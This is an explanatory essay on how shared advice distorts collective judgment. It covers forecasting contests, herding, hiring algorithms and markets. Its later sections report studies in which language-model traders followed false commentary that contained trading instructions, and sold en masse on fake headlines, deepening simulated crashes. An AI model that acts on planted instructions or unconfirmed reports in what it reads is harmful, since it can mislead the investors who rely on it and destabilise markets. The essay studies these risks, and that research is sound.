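The organiser of a forecasting contest usually wants to use the forecasts, and may get worse information if entrants can improve their chances of winning by misstating their beliefs. Misstated beliefs don't matter in an office basketball pool, because nobody uses the entries to predict the tournament.

### Exaggerating to win

Suppose ten people each give a probability for one event, and the best Brier score wins a prize. All ten have asked the same AI advisor and believe its answer of 70%. If nine report 0.7, the tenth can do the same and expect a tenth of the prize. But by reporting 0.71, the tenth wins the whole prize if the event happens, which they believe is 70% likely.

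A report of 0.71 misleads nobody, but the others can reason in the same way, and each wants to give a slightly more extreme report than the rest. In one stable outcome, seven people report 1 and three report 0. Each then expects a tenth of the prize, and nobody can gain by changing their report. The average report is still 0.7, but ten people who agree completely now appear to be sharply divided.

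Exaggeration can also distort the average when beliefs differ. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two forecasters, one who thinks an event has an 80% chance of happening and one who thinks it has a 90% chance. If both report truthfully, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which that forecaster thinks has a 20% chance. By reporting more than 90%, the first forecaster wins if the event does happen, which they think has an 80% chance. The average report then rises from 85% to more than 90%.

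Most forecasters care about accuracy as well as winning. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, model a forecaster who is scored with a proper scoring rule but also wants to beat a rival. They find that such a forecaster should typically exaggerate their probabilities towards 0 or 1.

In a simple version, winning is worth one point and has a weight of *w*, while the Brier score counts against the forecaster with a weight of 1 − *w*. The rival's report is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever happens. Someone who believes *p*, where *p* is above one half, should then report

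*p* + *w*(2*p* − 1) / (2(1 − *w*))

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. A person who believes 0.7 should report 0.75 if *w* is 0.2, and 0.9 if *w* is 0.5. Anyone who averages two such reports of 0.9 expects a Brier score of 0.25, instead of the 0.21 that the truth would have earned.

Lichtendahl and Winkler show that a decision maker who understands the forecasters' motives can correct for them. In the example with *w* at 0.5, a report of 0.9 implies a belief of 0.7. But everyone who believes 0.75 or more reports 1, so nobody can tell those beliefs apart.

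Real contestants think this way. Witkowski and colleagues quote Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest for statistical models of March Madness games. He modelled what rivals were likely to submit, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

### When exaggeration improves the average

A contest can also make a crowd more accurate, because people who want to stand out rely more on what only they know. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) studies a contest to predict a number, such as economic growth, in which the closest forecast wins. Everyone starts from the same public estimate and has some private evidence.

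The honest forecast is the most likely to be right, so moving slightly away from it reduces accuracy very little. But other people's forecasts cluster around the public estimate, so moving away from that estimate noticeably reduces the number of people who would share the prize. Each forecaster therefore gives their own evidence more weight than they would in an honest forecast.

Let *a* be the precision of each person's private evidence and *b* the precision of the public estimate, where precision is 1 divided by the error variance. An honest forecaster gives their own evidence a weight of *a*/(*a* + *b*). In a contest with very many entrants, the weight is

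(√(*a*² + 4*ab*) − *a*) / (2*b*)

If the public estimate comes from an AI advisor, and both it and each person's evidence have an error variance of 1, the results are as follows:

| | Weight on own evidence | Error variance of one forecast | Error variance of a very large crowd's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest forecasts | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Contest forecasts | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| Own evidence only | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

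The contest makes each person's forecast slightly less accurate but the average forecast much more accurate. Every honest forecast contains the AI's error, so that error remains in their average, while the errors in people's own evidence cancel out. Witkowski and colleagues cite a 2013 paper in which Lichtendahl and others reached a similar result, but add that better ways of combining forecasts consistently beat the simple average and can use truthful reports.

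The improvement depends on people having evidence of their own. If they have only the AI's estimate, they still give different answers to avoid sharing the prize, but the differences are pure noise.

### Herding to protect a reputation

People whose careers depend on looking competent may have an incentive to conform. In Scharfstein and Stein's *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990), managers sometimes ignore their own information and copy other managers' investments because they worry about what employers will think of them.

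Moreno de Barreda (2011) sets out a simple version of the model in *Reputational Herding*. Two managers decide in turn whether to make similar investments, which are equally likely to succeed or fail. Able managers receive informative signals, and two able managers always receive the same one. Others receive random noise, and no manager knows whether they are able.

Say that half of all managers are able and that their signals are right 80% of the time. The first manager follows their own signal, and the second manager's signal disagrees. If employers assume that both managers follow their signals, they will judge the second manager's chance of being able as follows:

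| Second manager's choice | If it proves right | If it proves wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the first manager's | 65% | 46% |
| Different from the first manager's | 53% | 13% |

The two signals cancel out, so either choice has an even chance of being right. Copying gives the second manager an average reputation of 56%, and dissenting gives 33%. Being wrong together barely hurts the managers' reputations, because able managers sometimes receive the same misleading signal.

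In a comment on the paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) show that the second manager may copy even when able managers' signals are independent, except in a special case that Scharfstein and Stein had assumed. But correlation strengthens the incentive to copy. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* likewise predicts more herding when experts' information is highly correlated, and less among experts with high reputations. If employers believe that good analysts all use the same AI advisor, an analyst who departs from its advice risks looking incompetent.

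Forecasters who care about their reputation can also shift their numerical forecasts towards the public estimate. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's 2006 model, if the audience assumes that forecasts are honest, the weight forecasters give their own evidence is the square of the weight they would give it in an honest forecast. With the numbers in the table above, that weight would fall from 0.5 to 0.25, and the error variance of a large crowd's average would rise from 0.25 to 0.56. An audience that understands the incentive won't be fooled, but the forecasters then reveal only part of what they know, perhaps just whether they expect a high or a low number.

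Ottaviani and Sørensen cite two studies of real forecasts in which forecasters who departed from the public estimate tended to go too far, as expected in a contest. Both incentives could still operate in different professions. In an experiment by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (*Looking into Crystal Balls*), people paid to appear well informed were more truthful when the outcome was more uncertain. A confident AI forecast could therefore discourage people from reporting evidence against it.

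### Scientists who share the credit

Private ambition can make a group more successful when dissenters try something nobody else would have tried. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists who can look for the structure of an important molecule by using X-ray crystallography or by building models through guesswork. Everyone agrees that crystallography is more promising, so chemists who simply choose the more promising method all use it, and the community has no alternative if it fails.

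Now suppose the chemists want a prize for solving the problem, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it. A chemist's chance of winning is the method's chance of success divided by the number of people using it. As in a betting pool, a method less likely to succeed can be worth choosing if few others choose it.

For example, let *n* chemists have a 0.6(1 − e^(−*n*/2)) chance of succeeding with crystallography and a 0.3(1 − e^(−*n*/2)) chance with model-building. Kitcher assumes for simplicity that the two methods never both succeed. With nine chemists, the chance that somebody finds the structure is:

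| | Using crystallography | Building models | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses the better method | 9 | 0 | 59% |
| Everyone tries to win the prize | 7 | 2 | 77% |
| Best division for the community | 5 | 4 | 81% |

If all nine chemists use crystallography, each has about a 6.6% chance of the prize. The first to switch has an 11.8% chance, and a second also gains by switching, but a third would not. Chemists acting in their own interest would therefore achieve most of the possible improvement. Unlike a bet on a neglected horse, which doesn't make the horse any faster, a chemist's switch to a neglected method gives that method a chance to work.

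The argument fails if a method needs many people to have much chance of success. A lone dissenter then gains nothing by switching, and a large community can remain stuck on one method. Kitcher suggests that laboratory directors could help by moving whole teams to another method at once.

Whether anyone switches also depends on what the chemists believe. If an AI advisor persuaded them all that model-building was only half as promising as it really was, a lone switcher would expect a chance of about 5.9%, and nobody would switch. Shared advice about which method is best does less damage than a shared mistake about how good the alternative is.

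### Paying for improvement

A sponsor can try to pay people only for what they add. One way is to publish a current forecast that anyone may change, and to pay each person for the improvement they make. If someone changes the forecast from *q* to *r*, and the outcome *y* is 0 or 1, the payment is

(*q* − *y*)² − (*r* − *y*)²

If the result is negative, the person pays the sponsor. Someone who believes the probability is *p* and makes a single change does best by moving the forecast from *q* to *p*, and expects to earn (*p* − *q*)².

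If the current forecast already matches the AI's answer, everyone who submits that answer earns nothing. A contrarian without evidence loses money on average. The sponsor's total cost depends only on the first and last forecasts, so with a starting forecast of 0.5 it can't exceed 0.25, however many people take part.

Predictable copying makes accurate dissent more profitable. Suppose the forecast starts at 0.5, the AI's forecast is 0.9, and the true probability is 0.6. A dissenter who knows the true probability expects to earn only 0.01 by moving the forecast to 0.6 first. But if the dissenter waits for someone to enter the AI's answer, moving the forecast from 0.9 to 0.6 earns 0.09 on average, and the person who entered 0.9 loses 0.08 on average. However, the published forecast stays wrong while the dissenter waits. When the AI is right, most of the money goes to whoever enters its answer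 first.

### Paying for contribution

Another approach is to collect everyone's forecasts and pay each person for how much they improve the average. If the average is *m* without a person's forecast and *c* with it, and the outcome is *y*, the payment is (*m* − *y*)² − (*c* − *y*)².

Kilgour and Gerchak (2004), in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, instead compare each forecaster's score with the average of the other forecasters' scores. The earlier example of the firm with ten analysts, nine of whom copied an AI advisor, shows the difference:

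| Average payment per event | Each of the nine | The tenth analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Others' average Brier score minus one's own | 0 | 0 |
| Improvement in the group's average forecast | −0.002 | 0.023 |

The contribution rule rewards reports that improve the group's average, but it also encourages exaggeration. Suppose nine people report the AI's estimate of 0.7 and the tenth believes the answer is 0.6. The tenth would have to report −0.3 to bring the average down to 0.6. Since the lowest possible report is 0, the tenth reports that, and the average falls to 0.63. This helps the group if the tenth person is right. But if three of the ten believe 0.6, and each reports 0 because they assume they are the only dissenter, the average falls to 0.49, which is further from 0.6 than the AI's estimate.

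Kilgour and Gerchak's rule doesn't have this problem, because a person's report can't change the other people's scores. Witkowski and colleagues adapt it to contests with a single prize, which they award by lottery. For one event and *n* forecasters, a person's chance of winning is

(1 + others' average Brier score − own Brier score) / *n*

This makes honest reporting the best strategy but hardly rewards a small improvement in accuracy. If nine people report 0.7 and the true probability is 0.6, a tenth who reports 0.6 has a 10.1% chance of winning, compared with 10% for also reporting 0.7. Witkowski and colleagues also design a version for many independent events, which holds a lottery on each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of events grows, the most accurate forecaster becomes almost certain to win the prize.

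### Answers that are more popular than people predicted

A majority vote can miss a correct answer that only a minority give. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 AI models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, though with 15 models, some of those correct answers were probably lucky guesses.

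*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes asking people both to vote and to predict how others will vote. The rule then selects the answer that gets more votes than people predicted.

One example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people wrongly say yes and expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no but expect to be outvoted. Suppose 60% of people say yes when the right answer is no, and 90% would say yes if the right answer were yes. People who know these percentages but not the answer will predict that between 60% and 90% say yes. The actual figure is 60%, so "no" is more popular than predicted.

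Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. It made 48% fewer on state capitals but only 14% fewer on general knowledge. On art prices, most professionals and laypeople knew that expensive works are rare. Majority voting counted this shared knowledge once for every voter, and the rule corrected for that.

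In principle, the rule can do the same for a shared AI answer. Suppose an AI advisor that is right 70% of the time answers "yes", and 80% of people copy it. The other 20% judge from independent evidence that is also right 70% of the time. "Yes" will get 94% of the votes if it is right and 86% if it is wrong. People who know all this will predict about 91% or 92% on average. If "yes" gets 86%, which is less than predicted, the rule selects "no", even though only 14% voted for it.

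But the rule works only if people can estimate well how many others copy the AI. If they think that 90% do, they will predict that about 96% will vote yes, and the rule will select "no" even when yes is right and gets 94%. If they think that only 60% do, they will predict about 83%, and the rule will select "yes" even when yes is wrong and gets 86%. If everyone copies the AI, there are no independent votes. If people also ask the AI to predict the vote, they may all make the same wrong prediction.

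A related payment rule, the Bayesian truth serum, pays for each answer according to the logarithm of the ratio of its actual to its predicted vote share. It pays separately for accurate predictions of the vote. In the example with 80% copying, people who vote "no" without evidence lose about 0.08 on average, while those who copy the AI get roughly zero. People whose own evidence supports "no" gain about 0.08 by voting that way. The rule therefore rewards dissent based on evidence and penalises dissent for its own sake, provided people predict the copying correctly.

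There is little evidence on how this works with AI models. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) tried a variant of the surprisingly popular rule on three AI markers, but treats the results as exploratory.

### Appointing a dissenter

A group with no real disagreement could ask a member to argue the other side. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues that compared this with sincere dissent. Each participant exchanged views about a compensation case with what seemed to be other people, but the experimenters had written the others' arguments in advance. The participant and most of the supposed members favoured low compensation. In some groups, one supposed member argued for high compensation, either as a sincere opinion or because the experimenter had asked for a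 devil's advocate. The arguments were the same in both cases. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case.

In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) report that in an earlier comparison, a devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more support for their original view. In their own study, they counted and rated the solutions people proposed, and found that sincere dissent worked better than a devil's advocate, even when people knew that the advocate really held the view they argued for.

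Nemeth suggests in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that people can't properly argue with someone who is only pretending to disagree. Nemeth adds that a sincere dissenter, even when wrong, can free others to think for themselves. That benefit comes from how people react to the disagreement, so it would not help an organiser who only averages private forecasts.

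Assigned dissent may still be better than none. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, gave a planning task to 25 groups. Groups with a devil's advocate took longer but produced better assumptions than those that used dialectical inquiry, a method of debating opposing plans. This comparison doesn't show whether either method is better than no assigned dissent.

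### Asking an AI to disagree

Anyone can ask an AI advisor for a contrarian forecast, and the AI has no sincere opinion to hide when it gives one. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) tested whether such forecasts would help people who don't know how accurate the AI is.

In the paper's main model, a person can be sure to benefit from an AI's forecast if the forecast has a known minimum relationship with the truth and its errors are not positively correlated with the person's own. If the errors are positively correlated, the AI has to be more accurate, or the person less accurate, to guarantee a benefit.

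Byun and Wilder used GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini on two sets of questions. One had 7,383 human forecasts from ForecastBench, and the other had predictions of the results of 43 social science survey experiments. They tried several prompts, including one for contrarian reasoning. They then combined the AI's forecasts with human forecasts that they had statistically recalibrated. The table shows average squared errors:

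| Questions and prompt | Correlation of AI and human errors | AI alone | Recalibrated human forecasts | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, ordinary | 0.963 | 0.451 | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| ForecastBench, contrarian | 0.498 | 0.216 | 0.154 | 0.153 |
| Survey experiments, ordinary | 0.216 | 0.0285 | 0.00524 | 0.00510 |
| Survey experiments, contrarian | −0.338 | 0.0351 | 0.00524 | 0.00490 |

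On ForecastBench, the contrarian prompt more than halved the AI's error but added almost nothing to the human forecasts when the two were combined. The starting errors are strange. Always answering 50% would give an error of 0.25, but the human forecasts before recalibration had an error of 0.514, even worse than the AI's. Pulling forecasts that bad towards 50% always improves them, even if the model has no new information. This could explain why the contrarian prompt helped the AI so much and the combination so little.

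The survey experiments are more encouraging. The contrarian prompt made the AI less accurate, but the combined forecast improved on the recalibrated human one by 6.5%, compared with 2.7% for the ordinary prompt. This suggests that the AI's opposition contained some information, though the gain is small and comes from one set of experiments. Of the 12 combinations of prompt and task, this pairing was the only one in which a positive error correlation became negative. On ForecastBench, asking the model to predict and correct human errors raised the correlation to 0.995.

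The useful test of an AI's contribution is whether it improves the combined forecast on new questions. A negative correlation alone doesn't prove that it does, since a program that always answered one minus the person's probability would disagree reliably without adding any information. Similarly, the role prompts discussed earlier for copies of one model reduced error correlation without clearly improving accuracy.

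### Advisors who are reliably wrong

An advisor who is usually wrong can be valuable to someone who knows it. On a yes-or-no question, doing the opposite of an advisor who is right 30% of the time gives the right answer 70% of the time. People don't seem to take advantage of this. In *Would You Use a South-Pointing Compass?*, Naborn, André and colleagues offered 278 people a bonus for predicting the winner of a baseball game. Participants could see the forecast of either a model that was right 50% of the time, which is no better than a coin toss, or one that was right 30% of the time. Of the participants, 78% chose the 50% model.

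Naborn and colleagues think people look for advice to follow and overlook advice they could reject. In another of their experiments, people's preference for an advisor who usually agreed with them was weaker when they were choosing a film to avoid rather than one to watch.

In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, a method that learned how to combine forecasts from 15 AI models gave nine of them negative weights, so a higher probability from one of those nine lowered the combined forecast. The weights depended more on how much a model's errors differed from the others' than on how accurate the model was.

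A model can have a negative weight without being wrong more often than right. Suppose the true value is 60, one model forecasts 65, and another forecasts 70. If the second model always errs in the same direction as the first but twice as far, doubling the first forecast and subtracting the second gives 60. The second model is useful because comparing its forecast with the first reveals their shared error.

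## What happens when the shared advice is wrong

Employers make their hiring decisions separately, but when several use the same software, all of them may pass over a good candidate whom it underrates. How much harm this does depends on whether anyone else has a reason to reconsider that candidate.

### Two firms and one ranking

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that firms can end up with worse staff because they all adopt a more accurate way of choosing them. In their main model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or an algorithm available to both. The algorithm is more accurate than either evaluator but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate still available.

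Suppose there are three candidates, worth 100, 50 and 0 to either firm. An evaluator puts the best candidate first 57.1% of the time, and the algorithm does so 59.5% of the time. Both make errors according to the Mallows model, one of those that Kleinberg and Raghavan use. Each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely, by a factor of 2 for the evaluators and 2.15 for the algorithm. The table shows the average value of the person a firm hires:

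| | Other firm uses its evaluator | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 62.1 | 61.5 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 63.6 | 61.7 |

Each firm gets a better hire by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But if both use it, each averages 61.7, less than the 62.1 they would average if both kept their evaluators.

The shared algorithm raises the average value of the first firm's hire from 71.4 to 73.3. The firm that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice, worth 50 on average. With separate evaluators, it would get a fresh opinion on the remaining candidates, and its hire would be worth 52.7 on average. The shared algorithm also leaves the best candidate without a job 12.9% of the time, compared with 11.6% for two less accurate evaluators.

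The best arrangement is for only one firm to use the algorithm. If both are using it and one goes back to its evaluator, that firm loses about 0.1 and the other gains about 2. Dissent therefore improves the firms' combined result here, even though the dissenter does worse.

The harm in this example occurs only if the algorithm puts the best candidate first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. Below that range, the firms would not both adopt the algorithm, and above it, the extra accuracy outweighs the loss of a second opinion. Kleinberg and Raghavan's own examples also show small losses. With three firms and four candidates whose values lie between 0 and 1, each firm averages about 0.551 with the shared algorithm and 0.552 without it. In another example, the shared algorithm lowers the total value of the hires by about 4%.

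Their general result requires two conditions:

- When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice on either list is better on average than the second choice on that list.
- A firm that hires second does better if the firm ahead of it used a less accurate ranking.

If both conditions hold, however accurate the evaluators are, there is some more accurate algorithm that both firms would adopt even though it would leave them collectively worse off. The conditions always hold in the Mallows model, but not in every plausible one. In another standard model of ranking errors, Plackett–Luce, sharing an algorithm makes no difference. Kleinberg and Raghavan even found a case with 15 candidates in which the second firm does better with the ranking its competitor used than with an equally accurate independent one.

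### How large the loss can be

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) shows that once no firm can gain by switching sources of advice, the total value of the hires is at least half of the best achievable total. This holds for any number of firms and any mixture of shared and private sources. It is a worst-case guarantee, and the usual loss may be much smaller. In the example above, two firms that share the algorithm achieve 98.5% of the best total.

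The guarantee assumes that no candidate has negative value and, roughly, that every source is more likely to rank two candidates correctly than incorrectly. An advisor that systematically underrates some good candidates violates the second assumption. The guarantee weakens as this bias grows, and with extreme bias there is no limit on the loss.

Raghavan has also argued that critics exaggerate the problem. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out that separate human evaluators share biases too, such as overrating attractive people, so replacing them with one algorithm loses less independent judgment than the models imply. They also simulated firms choosing among 1,000 candidates. Firms that all used the average of many separate estimates made the best hires, closely followed by firms that each used their own estimate. Firms that shared a single estimate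 did worst.

A shared system can work very well if it combines judgments that make different errors, although Hedden and Raghavan doubt that this is always practical. They give more weight to the objection that a shared algorithm favours familiar kinds of candidate and doesn't explore others. If no firm hires the people the algorithm underrates, nobody collects the evidence that would reveal the mistake.

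### Applicants whom every employer turns away

Shared software can also repeatedly reject the same person. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that used the vendor pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and pymetrics used a statistical model for each position, not a language model, to decide whether to recommend them. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% got no recommendations. In a simulation, applicants had to apply for 25 positions to bring the chance of this below 0.1%, whereas ten would have been enough if the decisions had been independent.

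Some of this excess might exist without shared software, because weaker applicants will do badly with many employers. Bommasani and colleagues compared their data with an experiment that sent 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large US companies, and found no excess there. But those applications were designed to be equally appealing, which would make repeated rejection less likely. Stronger evidence comes from running 939 real applicants through 495 of the vendor's models. Every applicant was recommended by at least 52 models, so none was unacceptable to all of them.

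Hedden and Raghavan add that if the number of jobs is fixed, a shared algorithm changes who goes without one but not how many people do. However, more people can go without jobs if firms waste interviews on the same applicants. Suppose three firms can each interview one person, and the three best applicants have chances of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 of passing any firm's interview. If all three firms interview the top applicant, they make 0.8 hires in total on average. If they each interview a different applicant, they make 2.1.

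In this case, avoiding the popular choice benefits both the dissenter and everyone else. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (Baek, Bastani and Chen, 2025) found that firms acting in their own interest would come close to the best possible result if they knew how many others were interviewing each applicant. A firm might need hundreds of past cases to estimate those numbers alone, so the hiring platform would have to publish them.

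### How AI traders move a price

In financial markets, shared judgments change the price that everybody pays. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, tested this with language models as traders. They divided each order into a part that corrects the price and a remainder:

order = λ × (true value − price) + remainder

The number λ measures how strongly a trader responds to a wrong price. If a share worth $120 trades at $100 and λ is 1.25, the corrective part of the trader's order is a purchase of 25 shares. If the trader buys 30, the remainder is 5. A remainder might come from a response to recent price movements, an analyst's opinion or a shortage of cash, so it isn't necessarily a mistake.

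If traders' remainders are unrelated, they mostly cancel out in a large market. If each remainder has variance *s*² and the average correlation between them is *r*, adding traders reduces the variance of the average remainder towards *rs*² but never below it, as with correlated forecasts. Ross and colleagues call *rs*² the risk floor.

In one test, seven models each responded five times to 64 scenarios that varied in mispricing, price trends, volatility and analysts' views, and each model's five answers to a scenario were averaged. The remainder had a variance of 0.021 for a single model, and averaging across more models could lower it no further than 0.010. This implies an average correlation of about 0.48, so even a large number of such models would be equivalent to only about two independent traders.

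More capable models were more alike. A pair's average score on general ability tests and whether the same company made both models together explained roughly half of the variation in how similar the pairs were, but having the same maker had no significant effect of its own. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in exam answers on Helm.

The evidence is weaker than it looks, however. The 21 pairs come from only seven models, each appearing in six pairs, so one unusual model could have a large effect on the results. Weaker models may also answer less consistently, which would lower their correlations even if they leaned in the same directions as stronger ones. And because Ross and colleagues removed only the response to mispricing, two models' remaining responses would be correlated if both reacted sensibly to the same analyst's report.

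### The same traders with good and bad information

Ross and colleagues then put AI traders in a simulated market for one asset, whose true value started at $100, rose to $120 and later fell to $90. Each market contained copies of a single model and traders who bought and sold at random, in varying proportions. When the information about the asset's value was sound, the price was closer to the true value in markets with more AI traders, because they agreed with one another and all pushed the price in the right direction.

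In a second test, every AI trader also read eight comments in each round. According to all eight, the displayed value was 25–30% too high and the traders should use a lower figure. Pricing got worse as the number of AI traders increased. In markets with only AI traders, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as in a market with only random traders.

| Model | λ | Average pricing error with sound information | Orders in the right direction with false commentary |
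|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 (Flash Lite, then Flash) | 1.51 | $1.33 | 68% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.25 | $1.69 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.15 | $2.10 | 42% |

When the comments were neutral, every order that an AI trader placed went in the right direction.

The false commentary included trading instructions, so the test partly measures whether the models follow instructions. A trader who fully believed the comments would value a $100 share at only about $77 to $80. This test had just three runs per version, and the earlier one had five. More importantly, the market had no informed sceptics with money to buy the underpriced asset. The results show that AI traders can make a market worse when they all believe the same false story, but not how far prices would move if better-informed people were also trading. Each market used only one model, so the results also don't show whether mixing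 models would help.

### Copying other traders and making the same mistake

Other research suggests that AI traders may copy one another less than people do. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee repeated an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino had run with finance professionals, but used four language models as the traders. The models followed their own private information in 61–97% of decisions, depending on the version of the experiment, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. The models ignored that information because of earlier trades in at most 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for the professionals. When the models did ignore it, they traded against the trend.

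The experiment's result is reassuring about herding, but each AI trader received a separate private signal. Investors who ask the same model about the same news effectively share one signal, so they can all make the same trade without copying each other. Hansen and Lee deliberately set this problem aside. They also found that models made very few rational decisions when red meant good news and green meant bad. A quirk like this could affect every copy of a model at once.

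In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) show mathematically that dependence on one model creates a risk that remains however many agents use it. They recommend limiting that dependence in advance because monitoring can't remove the risk. Their numbers are illustrative and don't show how large the risk is in practice.

Simulated markets of AI traders have also produced mixed results. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) finds that AI traders' human-like habits together produce familiar market patterns, and suggests that changing their instructions could make prices more stable. *Machine Spirits* (2026) concludes that it is hard to predict whether AI traders will create a bubble.

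### How many AI traders it takes to cause a crash

In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) looked for the point at which similar decisions cause a crash. They first tested three models that held shares in a company by showing them a fake headline about a regulator's investigation of it. DeepSeek's and Google's models always sold, and OpenAI's sold 77% of the time. When the models sold, they nearly always sold all their shares.

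Wang and Saxena then simulated a market in which each agent held 300 shares and followed one model's measured behaviour. The share was worth $100, and a group of value traders bought whenever it was cheaper. If a crash is a fall of at least 5%, the fake headline crashed a market of DeepSeek agents this often:

| Number of agents | Runs with a crash |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2% |
| 150 | 30% |
| 200 | 92% |
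| 300 | 100% |

Two hundred agents hold 60,000 shares. The same market fell only 2.6% when 120,000 shares were sold over ten minutes. Wang and Saxena say the difference arises because each agent sells its whole holding in one order and all the orders arrive within about four minutes, too quickly for the value traders to keep up.

The models sometimes reacted differently to false news. All three sold after reading a version of the fake press release that crashed the shares of Emulex, an electronics company, in 2000. But after reading a false report that hackers posted on the Associated Press's Twitter account in 2013, OpenAI's model almost always held its shares, usually citing the need for confirmation. Three hundred agents based on either of the other models crashed the market in every run, while agents based on OpenAI's had no effect. A mixture of models would therefore protect a market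 from some false stories but not others.

AI agents that react to falling prices can deepen a crash even without a false story to prompt them. In a simulated crash started by other traders, 400 DeepSeek agents deepened the fall from 9.2% to 17.3%. Agents using OpenAI's model didn't react to price changes and didn't deepen the fall.

The number of agents needed applies only to this simulated market, which resembles the market for a thinly traded share. Wang and Saxena report that the US broker Robinhood had more than 150,000 accounts with AI trading agents by September 2026. Those accounts would pose this danger only if enough of them held the same share and reacted the same way.

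With 400 agents in the simulation, a rule that froze their orders after a sudden price drop, without consulting the language model, reduced the average fall after the headline from about 9.6% to 1.1%. The trading pause that US exchanges use for shares in large companies never started after the headline, because it compares the price with a recent average, which was also falling.

### What financial authorities say

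Financial authorities have warned about correlated AI decisions. Hansen and Lee cite a 2024 report in which the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, raised the concern that widespread AI use could make markets more correlated. The blog post *Algorithmic Monoculture* quotes an April 2025 warning from the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee about "the potential for AI-based participants to take increasingly correlated positions". The committee reasoned that many firms might depend on a small number of models or data sets.

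The warnings have since become more urgent. According to Wang and Saxena, the Bank of England said in mid-2026 that autonomous AI agents could trigger a market meltdown. *Algorithmic Monoculture* reports that in June 2026 the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, called for supervisors to get a clearer view of herding and of correlated positions that result from AI models.

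These statements describe a possible danger, and the crashes that researchers use to illustrate it mostly predate today's AI advisors. Ross and colleagues point to the Flash Crash of 2010, when trading algorithms with similar rules briefly erased nearly $1 trillion of market value. The fake Emulex press release wiped out $2.2 billion in 16 minutes. Both events show that similar reactions can move prices quickly, but neither involved shared advice from language models.

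To trace a price movement to AI advice, researchers would need records of what investors asked, what they were told and what they traded. Baldinger had such records for one platform, but they showed investors moving into diversified funds, not making a shared mistake that disturbed the market.

### Whether contrarians would correct the price

If an AI advisor wrongly persuades people to sell, a contrarian can buy the shares cheaply and profit when the price recovers. Buying also pushes the price back towards its true value. This happened in Wang and Saxena's simulation. In one run with 400 agents, the price fell from $100 to about $91 and recovered within minutes.

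But the value traders in that simulation knew exactly what the share was worth. The amount they bought depended only on the price, so, unlike real contrarians, they never ran out of money. *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) argues that professional traders who bet against wrong prices mostly use other people's money, and that their clients may withdraw it after losses, forcing the traders to sell just when the prices are most wrong.

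Suppose a share is worth £100, but followers of an AI advisor have pushed its price down to £80. A fund manager recognises the mistake and invests £1 million of clients' money in 12,500 shares. More people then follow the advice, and the price falls to £60. The opportunity is now better, because a recovery to £100 would earn 67% on new purchases instead of 25%. But the fund has lost a quarter of its value, and worried clients withdraw half their money, so the manager sells 6,250 shares for £375,000. When the price finally reaches £100, the remaining shares are worth £625,000. Together with the £375,000 they withdrew, the clients have £1 million, so they have earned nothing even though the manager was right about the share's value.

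Borrowing makes the position more fragile. If the manager had also borrowed £1 million and bought 25,000 shares, a fall to £40 would have wiped out the clients' money. The lender could then sell the shares, and the clients would gain nothing from a later recovery. Forced sales can also push the price down further. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, automatic orders to sell after a 3% loss turned 400 of 450 shocks into price falls of more than half, because each sale triggered others.

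Contrarians also face a timing problem, because a bet on a horse race pays out within minutes of the result, while a share has no set date by which it must return to its true value. A trader who expects AI followers to keep selling may earn more by selling first and buying back later, which pushes the price further from that value for a while. Real contrarians also can't be sure that the price is wrong. The followers may have reacted to a genuine problem, and in the trading experiments described earlier, people who opposed the market against their own information usually lost money.

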